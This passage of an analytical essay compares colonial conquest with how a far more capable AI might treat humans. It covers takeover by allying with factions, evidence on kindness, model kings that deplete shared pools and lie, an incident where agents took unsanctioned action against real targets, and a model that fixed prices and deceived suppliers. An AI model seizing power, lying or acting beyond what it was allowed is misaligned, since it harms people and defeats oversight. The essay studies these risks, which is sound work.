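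Kokotajlo doubts that equipment alone explains these victories. If Cortés had given all his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and sailed away, they would probably not have taken over Mexico. They would have lacked the Spaniards' experience of earlier conquests, such as the conquest of the Canary Islands. The conquistadors knew how to win allies, and when they could get away with breaking their word. Kokotajlo describes takeover as largely a diplomatic process, in which each victory brings allies who help win the next one. An AI system might do the same by advising one human faction against the others until it became that faction's real ruler.

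#### Disease

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, objected that Old World diseases were the main reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded. He argued that losing most of its people weakens a society more than proportionally, because its chain of command falls apart. He thought the lesson for AI was to worry about engineered pandemics. Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success, and that even if it had cut the strength of the Mexica and the Incas by nine tenths, a force outnumbered 10,000 to one would still have been outnumbered 1,000 to one. He added a caveat limiting his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

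Before he began reading about the conquistadors, Kokotajlo wrote down predictions, and he later published the results in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He had been 80 per cent confident that he would give Cortés more than a one-in-ten chance of winning without smallpox, and he did. The Spaniards had ruled for months through the captive Moctezuma before the disease arrived. But Kokotajlo also thought the chance might be below one in two, which is hard to reconcile with dropping the caveat about smallpox altogether. The Mexica had driven Cortés out of their capital in 1520, and smallpox struck before he retook it. Kokotajlo's reading better supports his point about experience. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Mexica.

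#### Local allies

A reader referred Kokotajlo to historians such as Matthew Restall, who give local allies much of the credit for the Spanish conquests. On this view, Cortés and Pizarro helped bring down two recent and unpopular empires, then controlled much less of the country than they claimed. The Portuguese held some ports, often precariously, and achieved little in China or Japan. Kokotajlo accepted most of these facts but replied that by this standard Alexander did not conquer Persia either. He cares about the point after which the losers can no longer throw the invaders out, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive.

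Kokotajlo's explanation already included winning allies, so the objection does not refute it, though it does suggest that a small advantage is enough mainly where the population is divided. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to fight the Mexica, while the Mapuche, who united against invaders and had no emperor to capture, held out for centuries. When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, Kokotajlo mentioned parties that wandered around the Americas and starved, and said he did not know the full answer for the rest of the world. Without a count of the failures, his cases show that such a takeover is possible but not how often it succeeds.

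The conquests Kokotajlo cites show nothing about restraint. His argument would be just as strong if Cortés had governed Mexico kindly afterwards, and he wrote that it "doesn't prove anything about AI". The connection to restraint is at most indirect. A conqueror who depends on allies has to keep some promises to them, as Spain did with the Tlaxcalans. Pizarro had no such reason to spare Atahualpa after the ransom was paid.

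### Slight kindness

The argument about how a powerful AI would treat people developed in 2023, in an exchange between Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, who both work on AI safety. Soares thinks an AI with no concern for people would kill them while using the Earth for something else. Christiano estimated that an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. But he thought complete indifference was unlikely, because people show slight kindness even to creatures that can do nothing for them, though they seldom make large sacrifices for them. He argued that people kill cows because they benefit from it, and would not kill them for an arbitrarily small benefit.

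He estimated that humanity would give much more than a millionth of its resources to the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. He put world income at about $100 trillion a year, a millionth of which is $100 million. He guessed that killing humanity would increase a powerful AI system's resources by only a billionth or less. On these figures, a system with a thousandth of human kindness would let people live.

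Christiano's inference from humans to AI rests on a single example, as he acknowledged. Humans are the only minds of their type that anyone has observed, and they turned out to be slightly kind. He therefore found it strange to be confident that AI systems would be a million times less kind. He argued that a mind with many different preferences has many chances to include a kind preference, and that a small one uses too few resources for natural selection or training to remove it. He added that AI systems learn from human text and generally do better in training by treating people well. Critics answered that competition between AI systems might eventually eliminate even small uses of resources.

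Soares doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all the fish what they wanted, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. He expected that humans who met a young alien civilisation would likewise teach it their own values instead of fulfilling its wishes. He argued that there are many ways to care about the weak, and that most of them would leave people dead or changed beyond recognition.

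Christiano thought this misdescribed how ordinary people help others, because most people will try something else if the creatures they are helping hate the help. Soares changed his view slightly during the exchange, coming to think there was at least one chance in a thousand that an uncontrolled AI would keep humans alive and alter them to suit itself.

#### Missions and boarding schools

The history of missions mostly supports Soares. The Franciscans in California devoted their working lives to the people they baptised, which is far more than slight kindness. On Christiano's account, the friars should have changed their methods when people ran away, since running away is a clear refusal of help. Instead they sent soldiers after the runaways and kept recruiting, because they cared more about people's souls than about how long they lived.

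Secular reformers could be just as determined. In 1879 Richard Henry Pratt, an American army officer, opened a boarding school for Native children in Carlisle, Pennsylvania. The staff cut the children's hair, gave them English names and forbade them to speak their own languages. Pratt, whose formula was "Kill the Indian in him, and save the man," thought of himself as the Indians' friend and opposed people who wanted them dead.

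Brazil is the best evidence for Christiano's view, since FUNAI's field agents turned against contact in 1987 because of the deaths it caused. But they did so 77 years after the state began trying to settle isolated peoples.

In these cases, the aim of people's concern mattered more than its strength. A friar who cared enough to give up his career could do more damage than a trader who cared only about furs.

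### Land worth more than labour

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, brought Native Americans directly into the argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He was responding to people who say that the solar system is too large for superintelligent machines to bother with this planet. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so machines that enclosed the Sun to collect its energy would lose only that share if they left a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky compared this to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault can afford it, but he will not pay without a reason.

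Trade might seem to give the stronger side a reason for restraint. According to the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and exchanges 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

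The comparative advantage calculation assumes that Sylvania survives and keeps its fields. Freedonia saves one hour by trading. If it could save five by seizing the fields, even after counting the hours spent on the war, comparative advantage would not protect Sylvania. Europeans in America faced a similar choice, and Yudkowsky points out that Native people's labour "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on".

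His other example is horses, which owners could send to glue factories once cars had replaced them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) says that horses are still around because some people enjoy having them, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to make an AI system care about humans in that way.

Yudkowsky's argument fits the settlers of Virginia and California well, but it fits Potosí and the Great Lakes less well because Europeans there valued Indigenous people as miners, hunters and allies. A machine that could do every human job more cheaply would have little reason to keep people for their work.

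Yudkowsky was refuting only the claim that abundance by itself protects the weak. His argument doesn't answer Christiano, whose AI would slightly prefer to leave the gap that lets sunlight reach Earth. Some readers noted that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. Others replied that caring a little might not be enough. If machines were dismantling the Earth, air and food would become expensive to provide, and a machine willing to pay one dollar for a person's survival would let that person die.

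One reader also suggested that sparing the Earth would be no more generous than keeping national parks, since the Earth's share of the planets' total mass is probably no larger than the parks' share of the Earth's land. Another replied that parks occupy land of low economic value. India's conduct fits this reply, since India leaves North Sentinel alone but is building a port on Great Nicobar.

### Niceness, boundaries and coexistence

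In an essay on being "nicer than Clippy", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks debates about AI often leave out a large part of human ethics. Clippy is an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Carlsmith denies that humans differ from Clippy only in having better taste. Nice people also give some weight to what others want just because they want it, and respect boundaries such as those around a person's body, home and property. He imagines a law-abiding group of humans who spend all their money on paperclips. Their neighbours may think this a waste, but tolerant neighbours would not seize the money to spend it on something better.

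Carlsmith attributes this ethic to human liberals "on their current self-interpretation", a qualification that matters because many colonists also believed in property but decided for themselves what counted as property. John Winthrop's rule about fences and cattle allowed him to respect boundaries and still justify taking most of the Indians' land. Carlsmith accepts that serious harm inside a boundary, such as genocide, can justify crossing it. Sepúlveda's argument from human sacrifice had the same form. Carlsmith admits that the details are hard, and a large power gap makes them harder because the weaker side cannot insist on its own reading of the rules.

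He also notes that the practical benefits of tolerance often depend on roughly equal power, much as Hume thought justice did. He hopes that humans and AI systems will pass through a period when neither can dominate, and can agree on fair terms then. Māori and the British made a similar agreement at Waitangi in 1840, but the Crown broke its promises on a large scale once settlers outnumbered Māori. The treaty was still worth having, because in the 1990s New Zealand began to pay substantial compensation for breaches of it, which Māori might never have obtained without a signed agreement.

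Some writers are more optimistic and argue that powerful agents usually end up coexisting with others. People cooperate with bees, avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. Greater power makes it easier to destroy a rival, but also easier to avoid or cooperate with one, so these writers see no general reason to expect more catastrophes as one side grows stronger.

Conquest is evidence against that conclusion. Around the Great Lakes, in New Zealand and south of the Biobío River, the two sides coexisted while the weaker side could make war expensive, and the stronger side took most of the land once it no longer could. Counting plankton also makes catastrophe look rare, because it adds many creatures that have nothing people want. The relevant cases are those where the stronger side wants what the weaker side lives on.

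#### Contributions of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the dispute was largely about what kind of caring an AI system might learn. That year Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with online supplements. In one supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they accept that people can care slightly about almost any idea they come across. But they doubt that AI systems pick up preferences from every concept in their training text, and they call caring about people in the right way "a narrow target". Conquest has little bearing on how AI systems acquire preferences, though the missions and boarding schools do suggest that the target is narrow even for humans.

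In online discussions in 2026, some participants questioned whether humans were a hopeful example. They saw a great deal of ruthlessness in history and thought that even people who are not psychopaths often behave ruthlessly once they have enough power. Another objection is that the colonial comparison fails because colonists competed for territory, while an AI system wants nothing and does nothing until someone prompts it. This may be true of a simple chatbot, but developers are also building agents that pursue a goal through many steps, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry about much more capable versions of those agents.

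### The argument from conquest, premise by premise

Set out in full, the pessimistic argument about treatment has four premises:

1. Since 1492, groups with overwhelming power have usually done grave harm to weaker groups when they stood to gain by it.
2. They did this even though they recognised the weaker groups as human.
3. A far more capable AI system would stand to gain by harming humans.
4. It would care about humans no more than conquerors cared about the people they conquered.

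If all four are true, such a system would probably do grave harm.

#### Choice of cases

Writers choose Cortés because he won. People remember conquests better than cases in which a stronger group left a weaker one alone, so a list of famous cases exaggerates how often power leads to harm. But adding every island that nobody bothered to annex would also distort the list, because leaving them alone required no restraint, and the first premise is about cases in which the stronger side could have gained.

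Stronger peoples have sometimes shown restraint toward weaker ones. Britain gave up a profitable slave trade, and Philip II refused to let slavers sell captives from Brazil in the Caribbean. It still seems reasonable to say that stronger peoples usually don't show restraint, but nobody has drawn a proper sample of encounters across a power gap, so any percentage would be a guess.

#### Surviving records

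The conquerors wrote most of the records, which could make conquest look more or less cruel than it was. Cruelty led to sermons, lawsuits and inquiries, while a colonist who quietly paid fair wages left little trace. But killers also had reason to hide their killings, and did so in New South Wales after men were hanged for the Myall Creek massacre. In California, Benjamin Madley could count only recorded killings. Unrecorded killings are probably the larger gap, because people who behaved well had good reason to publicize it.

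The records also affect the second premise, because most of the statements that conquered peoples were human come from kings, popes and lawyers. There is less evidence of what the overseers and settlers who did much of the harm believed, though the men who killed their neighbours at Myall Creek can hardly have doubted that their victims were human.

#### Conquerors who still needed the conquered

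Spain's limit on the labour draft in Peru and Governor Leutwein's opposition to destroying the Herero both reflected a need for workers. An AI system that could run mines and factories by itself would not need human workers, so in this respect the history of conquest may suggest more restraint than such a system would show.

However, the need for labour also caused much of the suffering, especially on Hispaniola and in the Congo. A machine with no use for human workers would have no reason to force anyone to work. The settler colonies, where the newcomers wanted the land and could do without its inhabitants, are the closest comparison.

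#### How much there is to gain

The size of the gain in the third premise matters. A settler who gave up his claim lost most of what he had come for, while Christiano estimates that an AI system would lose a billionth of its resources or less by showing restraint. Cases where restraint required little sacrifice are therefore the closer comparison. One example is the Tanaru territory, which Brazil protected for one man and which covers about a hundred-thousandth of the country. It supports Christiano's estimate of human kindness, at least for the present day.

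But humans have also killed when they had little or nothing to gain, as the colonists did at Mystic and Trotha did in his war on the Herero. Fear and revenge help explain such killing. Christiano explicitly left spite out of his argument. An AI system might not feel spite, but it could still have strategic reasons to kill people who were fighting it.

A small average loss can also hide large losses for some members of a group. Ending forced labour on Hispaniola would have cost Spain as a whole a small part of its income, but it would have ruined many of the colonists, and the colonists controlled the workers. Christiano sees a similar danger in a war between AI systems. A system that built its forces a few days faster might win, even if it wrecked the human habitat in doing so. The AI systems as a group would lose very little by waiting, but a single system that waited could lose everything.

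#### Whether AI would resemble the conquerors

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI minds to be very unlike human ones, so they cannot treat conquerors as direct evidence of how AI would behave. They can still use conquest to warn that a mind that cared less about people than the conquerors did would do worse. That follows only if its other motives are the same. Conquerors also wanted rank and revenge, and a machine without those motives might do less harm even if it cared less about people. Christiano, by contrast, takes human kindness as a guide to AI, and the same reasoning would make human cruelty a guide as well.

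#### Moral change since 1500

Moral change since 1492 gives the optimist some evidence against the fourth premise. Most people now condemn what the conquistadors did, and international law recognises Indigenous peoples' rights to their land. An AI system trained on modern text would learn from these attitudes too, although how far they would shape its persona is an empirical question.

But much of the change came after the conquerors had taken the land, when condemning them required little sacrifice. The recent surge in clearing on isolated peoples' land in Brazil suggests that the new attitudes are less reliable where the land is still valuable.

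The change also depended on pressure from the people being mistreated. In a 2024 discussion of the exchange between Christiano and Soares, one contributor argued that humans became better at caring for others because those others could object and force them to improve. Mexican villagers sued landowners, slaves in Jamaica rebelled, and Brazil's main Indigenous organisation took the government to the Supreme Court. If an AI system gained overwhelming power before it had learned to treat people well, people might have no comparable way to correct it.

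## Whether an AI persona would inherit human restraint: evidence from 2025 and 2026

Christiano, Soares and Yudkowsky were arguing mostly about machines that nobody had built, but researchers can now check whether training existing language models on human text gives them anything like human restraint. This would require the text to contain examples of restraint, training to select a character who shows it, and that character to keep showing it when it has power over someone. There is some evidence on all three points, though most of it comes from work with other aims.

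### How a model acquires a character

Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compare a language model to an author. The Assistant, their name for the persona that users talk to, is one of many characters the author could write. A model trained on Spanish chronicles should therefore be able to continue a passage in the voice of Las Casas or an overseer.

On this account, every example in post-training is also evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. That would explain a strange result from 2025, in which a model trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more probable. The wider change did not appear when the training requests openly asked for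 insecure code. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States had 38 states, which was last true in 1889. Evidently, a small cue in training can make a modern model produce a nineteenth-century character.

Studies of models' internal activity support the same picture. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern of activity that strongly controlled this kind of misbehaviour and also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Other researchers found that models represent the Assistant much as they represent helpful, professional people, and that this part of the representation exists before post-training.

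If the Assistant resembles a helpful professional, its closest counterparts in the history of conquest are the notaries, lawyers and clerks who worked for the conquerors. Palacios Rubios wrote the Requirement, and Oviedo carried it ashore for a captain although he thought the procedure absurd. Edmund Morel, a shipping clerk, inferred abuses in the Congo from his firm's records and spent years exposing them. Helpful professionals could therefore assist abuses or expose them, but few of these people ever held overwhelming power themselves.

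The Assistant also draws on fictional machines. When researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a line about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think nothing in its post-training could have rewarded that goal. They cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who added more descriptions of AI systems to pretraining text. The finished assistant behaved better when the added descriptions showed good behaviour and worse when they showed bad behaviour. Stories in which machines treat people as Cortés treated the Mexica may therefore have some effect on how AI systems behave.

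A human-like persona may not be kind. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar human traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. An Assistant that believed people had mistreated it might want revenge, whether or not it was conscious. This weakens the hope that an AI would lack the conquerors' worse motives.

#### How much the persona explains

Marks and colleagues do not know how much of a model's behavior the Assistant's character explains. The underlying model might have its own goals and only play the Assistant, or it might resemble a neutral simulator, with all the goals belonging to the characters. There are also possibilities in between. For example, post-training that rewards keeping users engaged might teach a model to switch characters until the user stays, even if none of the characters wants to keep the user there.

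Neural networks have learned to win at chess and Go without human examples, so goal-directed behaviour does not have to come from a persona. Marks and colleagues think that much more post-training could produce more goal-directed behaviour of this kind. They also note that their methods may detect human-like representations more easily than unfamiliar ones, which would make their theory seem better supported than it is.

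One of their own experiments is hard to interpret, because the Assistant's preferences affected text that was supposed to come from the user. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between a task the Assistant usually likes and one it avoids. The model gave an 88 per cent chance to the result that led to the preferred task and 1 per cent to the other. Before post-training, the same model gave about even odds across many versions of the test.

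### Models trained only on old text

Modern training data mixes text from several centuries, so it is hard to tell what any one century contributes. Some researchers have therefore built period-text models, which are trained only on text written before a chosen date.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called TypewriterLM on about 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98 per cent came from digitised books in Harvard's library. They removed library stamps, web addresses and other traces of later periods. Post-training was harder, because the usual examples come from modern people or AI systems. They instead took the answers from old documents and limited each answer to words from its source passage, apart from common words such as "the". Some of the practice dialogues came from parliamentary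 debates of the 1850s and 1860s, with a politician's speech as the assistant's reply.

A larger model, Talkie-1930, has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with TypewriterLM's 7 billion. Its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Luo and colleagues report that it can name the American president of 1936, so the training data must have included some later text.

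The result most directly relevant to conquest comes from a smaller model. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained the model on 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875, mostly British. They mapped how it represents fifty words connected with civilisation and empire, so that words it treats as similar lie close together. "Progress" lay near "conquest", "empire", "dominion" and "missionary". In a modern model it lay near "improvement", "invention" and "machine".

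This is suggestive but weak evidence about attitudes. The researchers picked words about empire, which made it more likely that "progress" would appear next to one of them. Flattening such a map to two dimensions also distorts the distances between words. Two words can also be close because writers often discuss them together, including writers who object to the connection. For example, the House of Commons committee of 1837 wrote at length about colonisation and civilisation while condemning much of what colonists had done.

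The tests of TypewriterLM and TimeCapsule cover language and historical knowledge, not how the models treat anyone weaker. A more direct experiment would give the same power to two models of equal size, one trained on old text and one on modern text, and compare how they used it. Models as small as TypewriterLM and TimeCapsule might perform too badly for the result to mean much.

### Whose attitudes the text records

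Published text over-represents people who could publish. Parliamentary and legal documents make up 37 per cent of TimeCapsule's collection, and its masculine pronouns outnumber the feminine by five to one. Grigorian and Yaghoobian note that distant countries appear in the collection mainly as places to govern, trade with, convert or fight over. They kept these imbalances so that historians could use the model to study the period's prejudices.

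Such a collection seldom includes conquered people's own words. Davy, an Aboriginal stockman who saw the killings at Myall Creek, could not testify, so the trial records lack his account. Accounts of the Taíno come almost entirely from Spaniards. A model trained on this material would learn much more about what colonists felt than about what they did to people.

Modern training text, by contrast, includes Las Casas's *History*, first printed in 1875, and the testimony Congolese witnesses gave to Leopold's commission. It also includes work by Indigenous writers and many histories that condemn conquest. A persona drawn from this text would probably say that the conquerors were wrong.

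An AI persona's condemnation of conquest may not be much evidence of how it would act. Most people who now condemn Pizarro have never had the chance to take a fortune in gold as he did. Text records the principles people profess more fully than what they give up to follow them, and Spanish rulers professed many principles. A model trained to predict text can learn both the condemnation and the conquerors' conduct, because histories describe both. Only a test in which the model has something to gain can show which one the persona follows.

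### A king over a shared resource

In May 2026, Borah ran a test of this kind in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, using a simulation called SovSim. Four agents, all run by the same language model, share a pool worth $120 for up to twelve rounds. In each round, an ordinary agent may take up to $30. Whatever is left then doubles, up to $120, but if less than $12 is left, the pool is permanently lost.

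In one version all four agents are equals. In another, a "boss" moves last, after seeing what the three "workers" took, but has the same $30 limit. In a third, a "king" also moves last but may take everything the three "peasants" have left. In the harshest version the king also tells the peasants how large the pool is before they choose, and may lie. Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models, for 55 runs per version.

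| Version | Limit on the strongest agent | Runs that lasted twelve rounds | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals | $30, as for everyone | 52 of 55 | 11.7 |
| Boss | $30 | 36 of 55 | 9.5 |
| King | None | 15 of 55 | 5.0 |
| King who may lie | None | 7 of 55 | 3.7 |

When playing the king, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash kept the pool from running out in all five runs, DeepSeek-V3.2 in three and OpenAI's o3 in two. The other seven models never did. Mistral-Large-3 and Gemma-3-27B emptied the pool in the first round of every run. Gemini's king took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in only one of the twelve rounds, although its peasants did so in every round.

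#### What the payoff rule rewards

An agent's earnings in each round are

(what it takes) / 3 + (what remains after everyone has taken) / 4

If the peasants take nothing, a king who takes all $120 earns 40 and ends the game. A king who takes $60 earns 20 + 15 = 35, and the other $60 doubles back to $120, so he can do the same in the next round. Over twelve rounds he earns 420. A completely selfish king would earn slightly more, 425, by taking $60 for eleven rounds and everything in the last.

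A greedy but far-sighted king would therefore leave half the pool, so doing this does not count as restraint under the definition used here. Such a king resembles the invented ruler who pays the villagers wages because forced labour would bring in less. Emptying the pool at once harms the king's own interests as well as the peasants'.

The models often failed to follow the sustainable policy when they held power, but this does not seem to be because they couldn't do the arithmetic. When Borah asked six of them separate questions about the game, they chose the sustainable plan over immediate profit at least 92 per cent of the time. GPT-4o-mini answered every question about sustainable amounts correctly, yet as king it took almost everything in the first round.

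The last round is a better test of regard for the weak, since nothing left in the pool will grow again. GPT-4o's king, the most restrained of Borah's first six, had been taking about $15 a round, but in the twelfth and last round it took about $75. Its written reasoning began, "This is the final month, so there is no need to consider sustainability". Every extra $12 it took in that round brought it $1 and cost the three peasants $9 between them. On these figures, the extra $60 earned the king $5, about 2 per cent of its earnings for the whole game, and cost the peasants $45, so slight kindness would have been enough to stop it.

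The models' stated reasons were also a poor guide to their actions. Two annotators judged whether samples of the kings' reasoning showed concern for the group or for the king alone. They marked 57 per cent of the samples from Llama-3.3-70B as concerned with the group, but its kings took $60 in the first round and the pool never lasted beyond the second. When kings could lie about the size of the pool, the six models in the main study did so in 108 of 115 rounds, though the instructions told them that the figure they announced need not be true.

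#### How far to trust the result

SovSim gives no direct evidence of how a model would treat people, because the dollars were imaginary and the peasants were copies of the model that played the king. The instructions, as Borah prints them, do not tell the king to maximise its earnings, but the game has a payoff formula, so the models may have treated it as a puzzle with a right answer.

The word "king" might also have led a model to imitate a greedy king from literature. Borah checked this by calling the players "Agent A" and "Agent D" instead. GPT-4o-mini still took 98 per cent of what was available, and GPT-4o still took about 30 per cent on average. This is reasonable evidence that the models weren't imitating literary kings, though only for those two models. Borah used settings that make a model's output nearly repeatable, and several models gave identical results five times, which is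 closer to one observation than to five. All eleven models had also fallen well behind the leading ones by the end of 2026.

### What people do with the same power

SovSim copies a laboratory experiment with human players, *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011), in which American students played once, for real money, in anonymous groups of four. In the 19 groups with a king, the three peasants together left about $70 of the $120, and the king then took about $48 of what they left, on average.

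Human kings took $18.16 beyond $30, but Borah treats $18.16 as the full amount and so concludes that GPT-4o, which took $17.40 in its first round, behaves almost exactly like a person. The mistake is easy to make, since the original paper says that kings "take $18.16" and only the description of its graph makes the meaning clear. On the corrected figure, four of the six models took much less than people did in the first round, and two took more.

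Even this comparison is unfair to the students. They played only one round, while a model playing the king in its first round has earnings from eleven more rounds to protect. A fairer comparison is with GPT-4o's last round, when it also had no future earnings to lose. The students took about $48 and GPT-4o took about $75. By that measure, the model that had looked most restrained was harsher than the average student, though it had no real money at stake.

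Cox and colleagues also ran a version with the same possible payoffs but different starting property. Each player began with $10 and could put some of it into a group fund, which tripled the contributions. The king could then take any amount of the peasants' tripled contributions. These were worth about $47, and kings took an average of 63 cents, compared with the $18.16 they took from the common pool. Groups with a king earned significantly less in the common-pool version than in the group-fund version, though there were only 19 groups in each.

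In the student game, people with the power to take everything were evidently more reluctant to take what others had visibly given up than to take from a pool that had never belonged to anyone. Colonists often described the land they wanted as belonging to no one. John Winthrop pointed out that the Indians had not fenced theirs, and Leopold's state claimed everything it could call vacant. The game cannot show that such descriptions made theft easier, but its result is consistent with that idea.

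#### Dictator games

In a dictator game, the simplest laboratory version of a power gap, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Christoph Engel's *Dictator Games* (2011) combined the results of more than a hundred papers and found that people gave away 28 per cent on average. More than a third gave nothing, and about one in six split the money equally.

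These figures depend on what else the dictator can do, so they are weaker evidence of ordinary human kindness than they look. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List let some players take money from the stranger as well as give it. About seven in ten gave something when they could only give. About a third did when they could also take a dollar, and about a tenth when they could take up to five. Many givers apparently wanted to avoid making the meanest choice the rules allowed. Conquerors could always take, so the version that allows taking is the closer comparison.

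Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues reported in 2024 that ChatGPT tended to behave more altruistically in such games than the typical human player. But the dictator game is famous, and a model's training text contains a lot about how decent people play it. SovSim's kings faced a less familiar situation, and most of them did worse.

### When the target is a real person

In July 2026, AI agents acted against real targets instead of players in a game during a routine test of hacking ability by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The agents had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI said no harm resulted from the actions of the model it later studied, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

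The institute replayed the scenario to find out why this had happened, and published the results that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The model attacked no less often when the researchers told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said it would be harmful.

This is the closest we have to a test of the Recognition Thesis on a machine. The model had the relevant fact and could supply the moral judgement, but neither changed what it did. The Spanish Crown's governors also knew that the Taíno were free people whom nobody should harm, but sent them to the mines anyway. In both cases, an assigned task seems to have outweighed what the agent would have said about the victim if asked.

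Another possible explanation is that the model did not believe what the researchers told it, since people who test models often invent realistic victims. If so, the replay shows that a bare statement did not convince the model, but not how it would treat someone it believed was real. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from caution during tests. Testing with filters off also shows what a model can do without some of its usual safeguards, but is weak evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

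### Where the human comparison breaks down

An AI system is not human, so it cannot reason from shared descent the way Gerónimo de Mendieta did about Indians he found utterly strange. Post-training teaches the Assistant that it is an AI, though a persona may sometimes write as if it were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why people crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and what sugar does to "our bodies". A more capable system would be unlikely to make this mistake.

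Losing shared humanity may matter less than it seems, because it restrained conquerors so little. A greater danger for a helpful persona may be the argument for tutelage, that the more capable should govern the less capable for their own good. Sepúlveda made this argument for Spanish rule over the Indians, and Vitoria would not rule it out if the Indians really were less capable. A machine that really was far more capable than people could make the same argument with better evidence. Post-training selects for wanting to help, as the missions did, and the friars in California were eager to help even people who were trying to leave.

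Training on human text also does not reproduce the conditions in which the writers lived. Much of the decent behaviour in that text comes from people who had to answer to neighbours, employers and courts. Outside enforcement also accounted for much of the restraint in the historical cases. A model can learn the habits of people who live under the law, and some of those habits might last without enforcement. SovSim gives a small reason to doubt this, because a fixed limit on the strongest agent saved many pools that the same models destroyed without one. Nobody could break that limit because it was built into the game, whereas the Laws of Burgos left the colonists' neighbours to enforce the limits they set.

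Developers can monitor a model, retrain it or switch it off, which gives them more control than the Crown had over Ovando. But those powers are useful only while the developers are stronger than the system, so they would be least reliable across a power gap, where people would need them most.

Conquering societies also included dissenters. Montesinos preached against the colonists he lived among, William Hobbs reported the killings at Myall Creek, and FUNAI's own agents turned against contact. If one company runs millions of copies of a single persona, the copies may all overlook the same wrong, and possibly none would object. But if the persona reliably refused to abuse its power, every copy would refuse, whereas Las Casas was one person. Copies given different instructions could still behave differently.

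Post-training can change a character far more directly than any law or sermon changed a colonist. It might produce restraint that hardly any human has shown, such as willingness to be switched off by someone weaker. Marks and colleagues suggest writing new examples of such characters for models to learn from, because existing stories contain so few. Post-training can also remove restraint, deliberately or by accident, as the training on insecure code did. Instructions alone can weaken it too. When Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximize profit in a simulated business, it fixed prices with competitors and lied to suppliers, although its developers had not trained it to swindle.
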